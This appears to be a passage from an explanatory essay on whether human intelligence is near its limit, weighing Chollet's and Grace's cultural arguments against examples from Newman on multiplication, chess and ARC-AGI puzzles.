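François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that intelligence is not a property of the brain alone. In his view, a mind develops within a particular body, environment and culture, and specialises in the problems it meets there. Most of what lets people solve hard problems is in their language, tools and institutions. A child with Einstein's brain who grew up without human contact would not have discovered relativity, so a better brain by itself might achieve very little.

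The best reply is the example of apes that live with people. Sotala mentions Bostrom's example of animals that can't reach human levels of thinking even after intensive training by humans. They have access to human culture, but their brains can't make use of it. Human achievements require both culture and a brain that can absorb it, and a better brain might absorb more. AI systems can also build on human culture, because they learn from a large part of what people have written.

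Grace makes a related argument about power by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world. Bob owes this to knowledge that other people discovered and passed on, and to systems such as banks and the internet that let people work together. Even within one society, she finds that intelligence makes a fairly modest difference, citing estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

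So a machine twice as intelligent as any person would not have technology twice as good. It could buy a larger share of the technology that everyone already uses, but on its own it would add little to that technology.

Grace herself answers much of the argument from shared knowledge. AI systems can read most of what people have published, and she guesses that they would absorb information and coordinate better than people do. At one kilowatt per copy, Legg's data centre could run twice as many copies as the Manhattan Project had workers, and they could exchange results without being limited to human reading and writing speeds. The argument is strong against a lone machine genius, but it helps the case for a collective superintelligence because it attributes human success to the same kind of cooperation.

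Copies would still lack some of what a society provides. Grace points out that a factory contains knowledge nobody has written down, and that people learn many habits by living among others. A person can also own property, sign contracts and hold a job. People might not give AI systems those rights, and owners might keep the money their systems earn. These limits affect what a machine could do with its intelligence, but they don't show that human thinking is near its best.

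### A shortfall that varies by task

The human shortfall is far larger in some kinds of thinking than in others. Steve Newman, a software developer, uses multiplication and chess as examples in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (2025). He writes that the processor in a cheap smartphone multiplies more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime, and that each pair takes about as much energy as 0.00003 grams of fat contains. The calculation consists of a few million very simple steps, but people have to use large parts of their brains to handle one digit at a time.

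Chess engines have a much smaller lead. In 1997, Deep Blue needed 480 custom chips to win two games against Kasparov, draw three and lose one. A laptop can now beat any person, but it can't play as much chess in a second as a person plays in a lifetime. Newman thinks people do comparatively well because chess depends partly on judging complex patterns, which brains are good at, and only partly on checking thousands of lines of play. Engines pulled far ahead when they combined fast search with neural networks that supplied some of that judgement.

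He suspects that human brains are no better suited to most of the work people value than they are to chess. He thinks people may be near a universal limit in running a research programme or finding the principle behind a set of data, but sees no evidence for it. Evolution shaped people to make simple tools and manage relationships, and those skills may have little in common with science. If he is right, the room above human ability should be smallest in seeing, moving and dealing with other people, which evolution had the longest time to improve.

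People are not necessarily near the ceiling on tasks that are difficult for machines. Newman's example of a remaining human advantage was Chollet's ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model reportedly solved 92% of a public set at a cost of about $2,900 per puzzle, while Newman could usually see the main idea in five to ten seconds. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52 cents per puzzle. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but the cost fell by a factor of more than 5,000. The human advantage had come from the machines' poor methods. Since people can also solve most of these puzzles, the main room to improve on human performance is in speed and cost.
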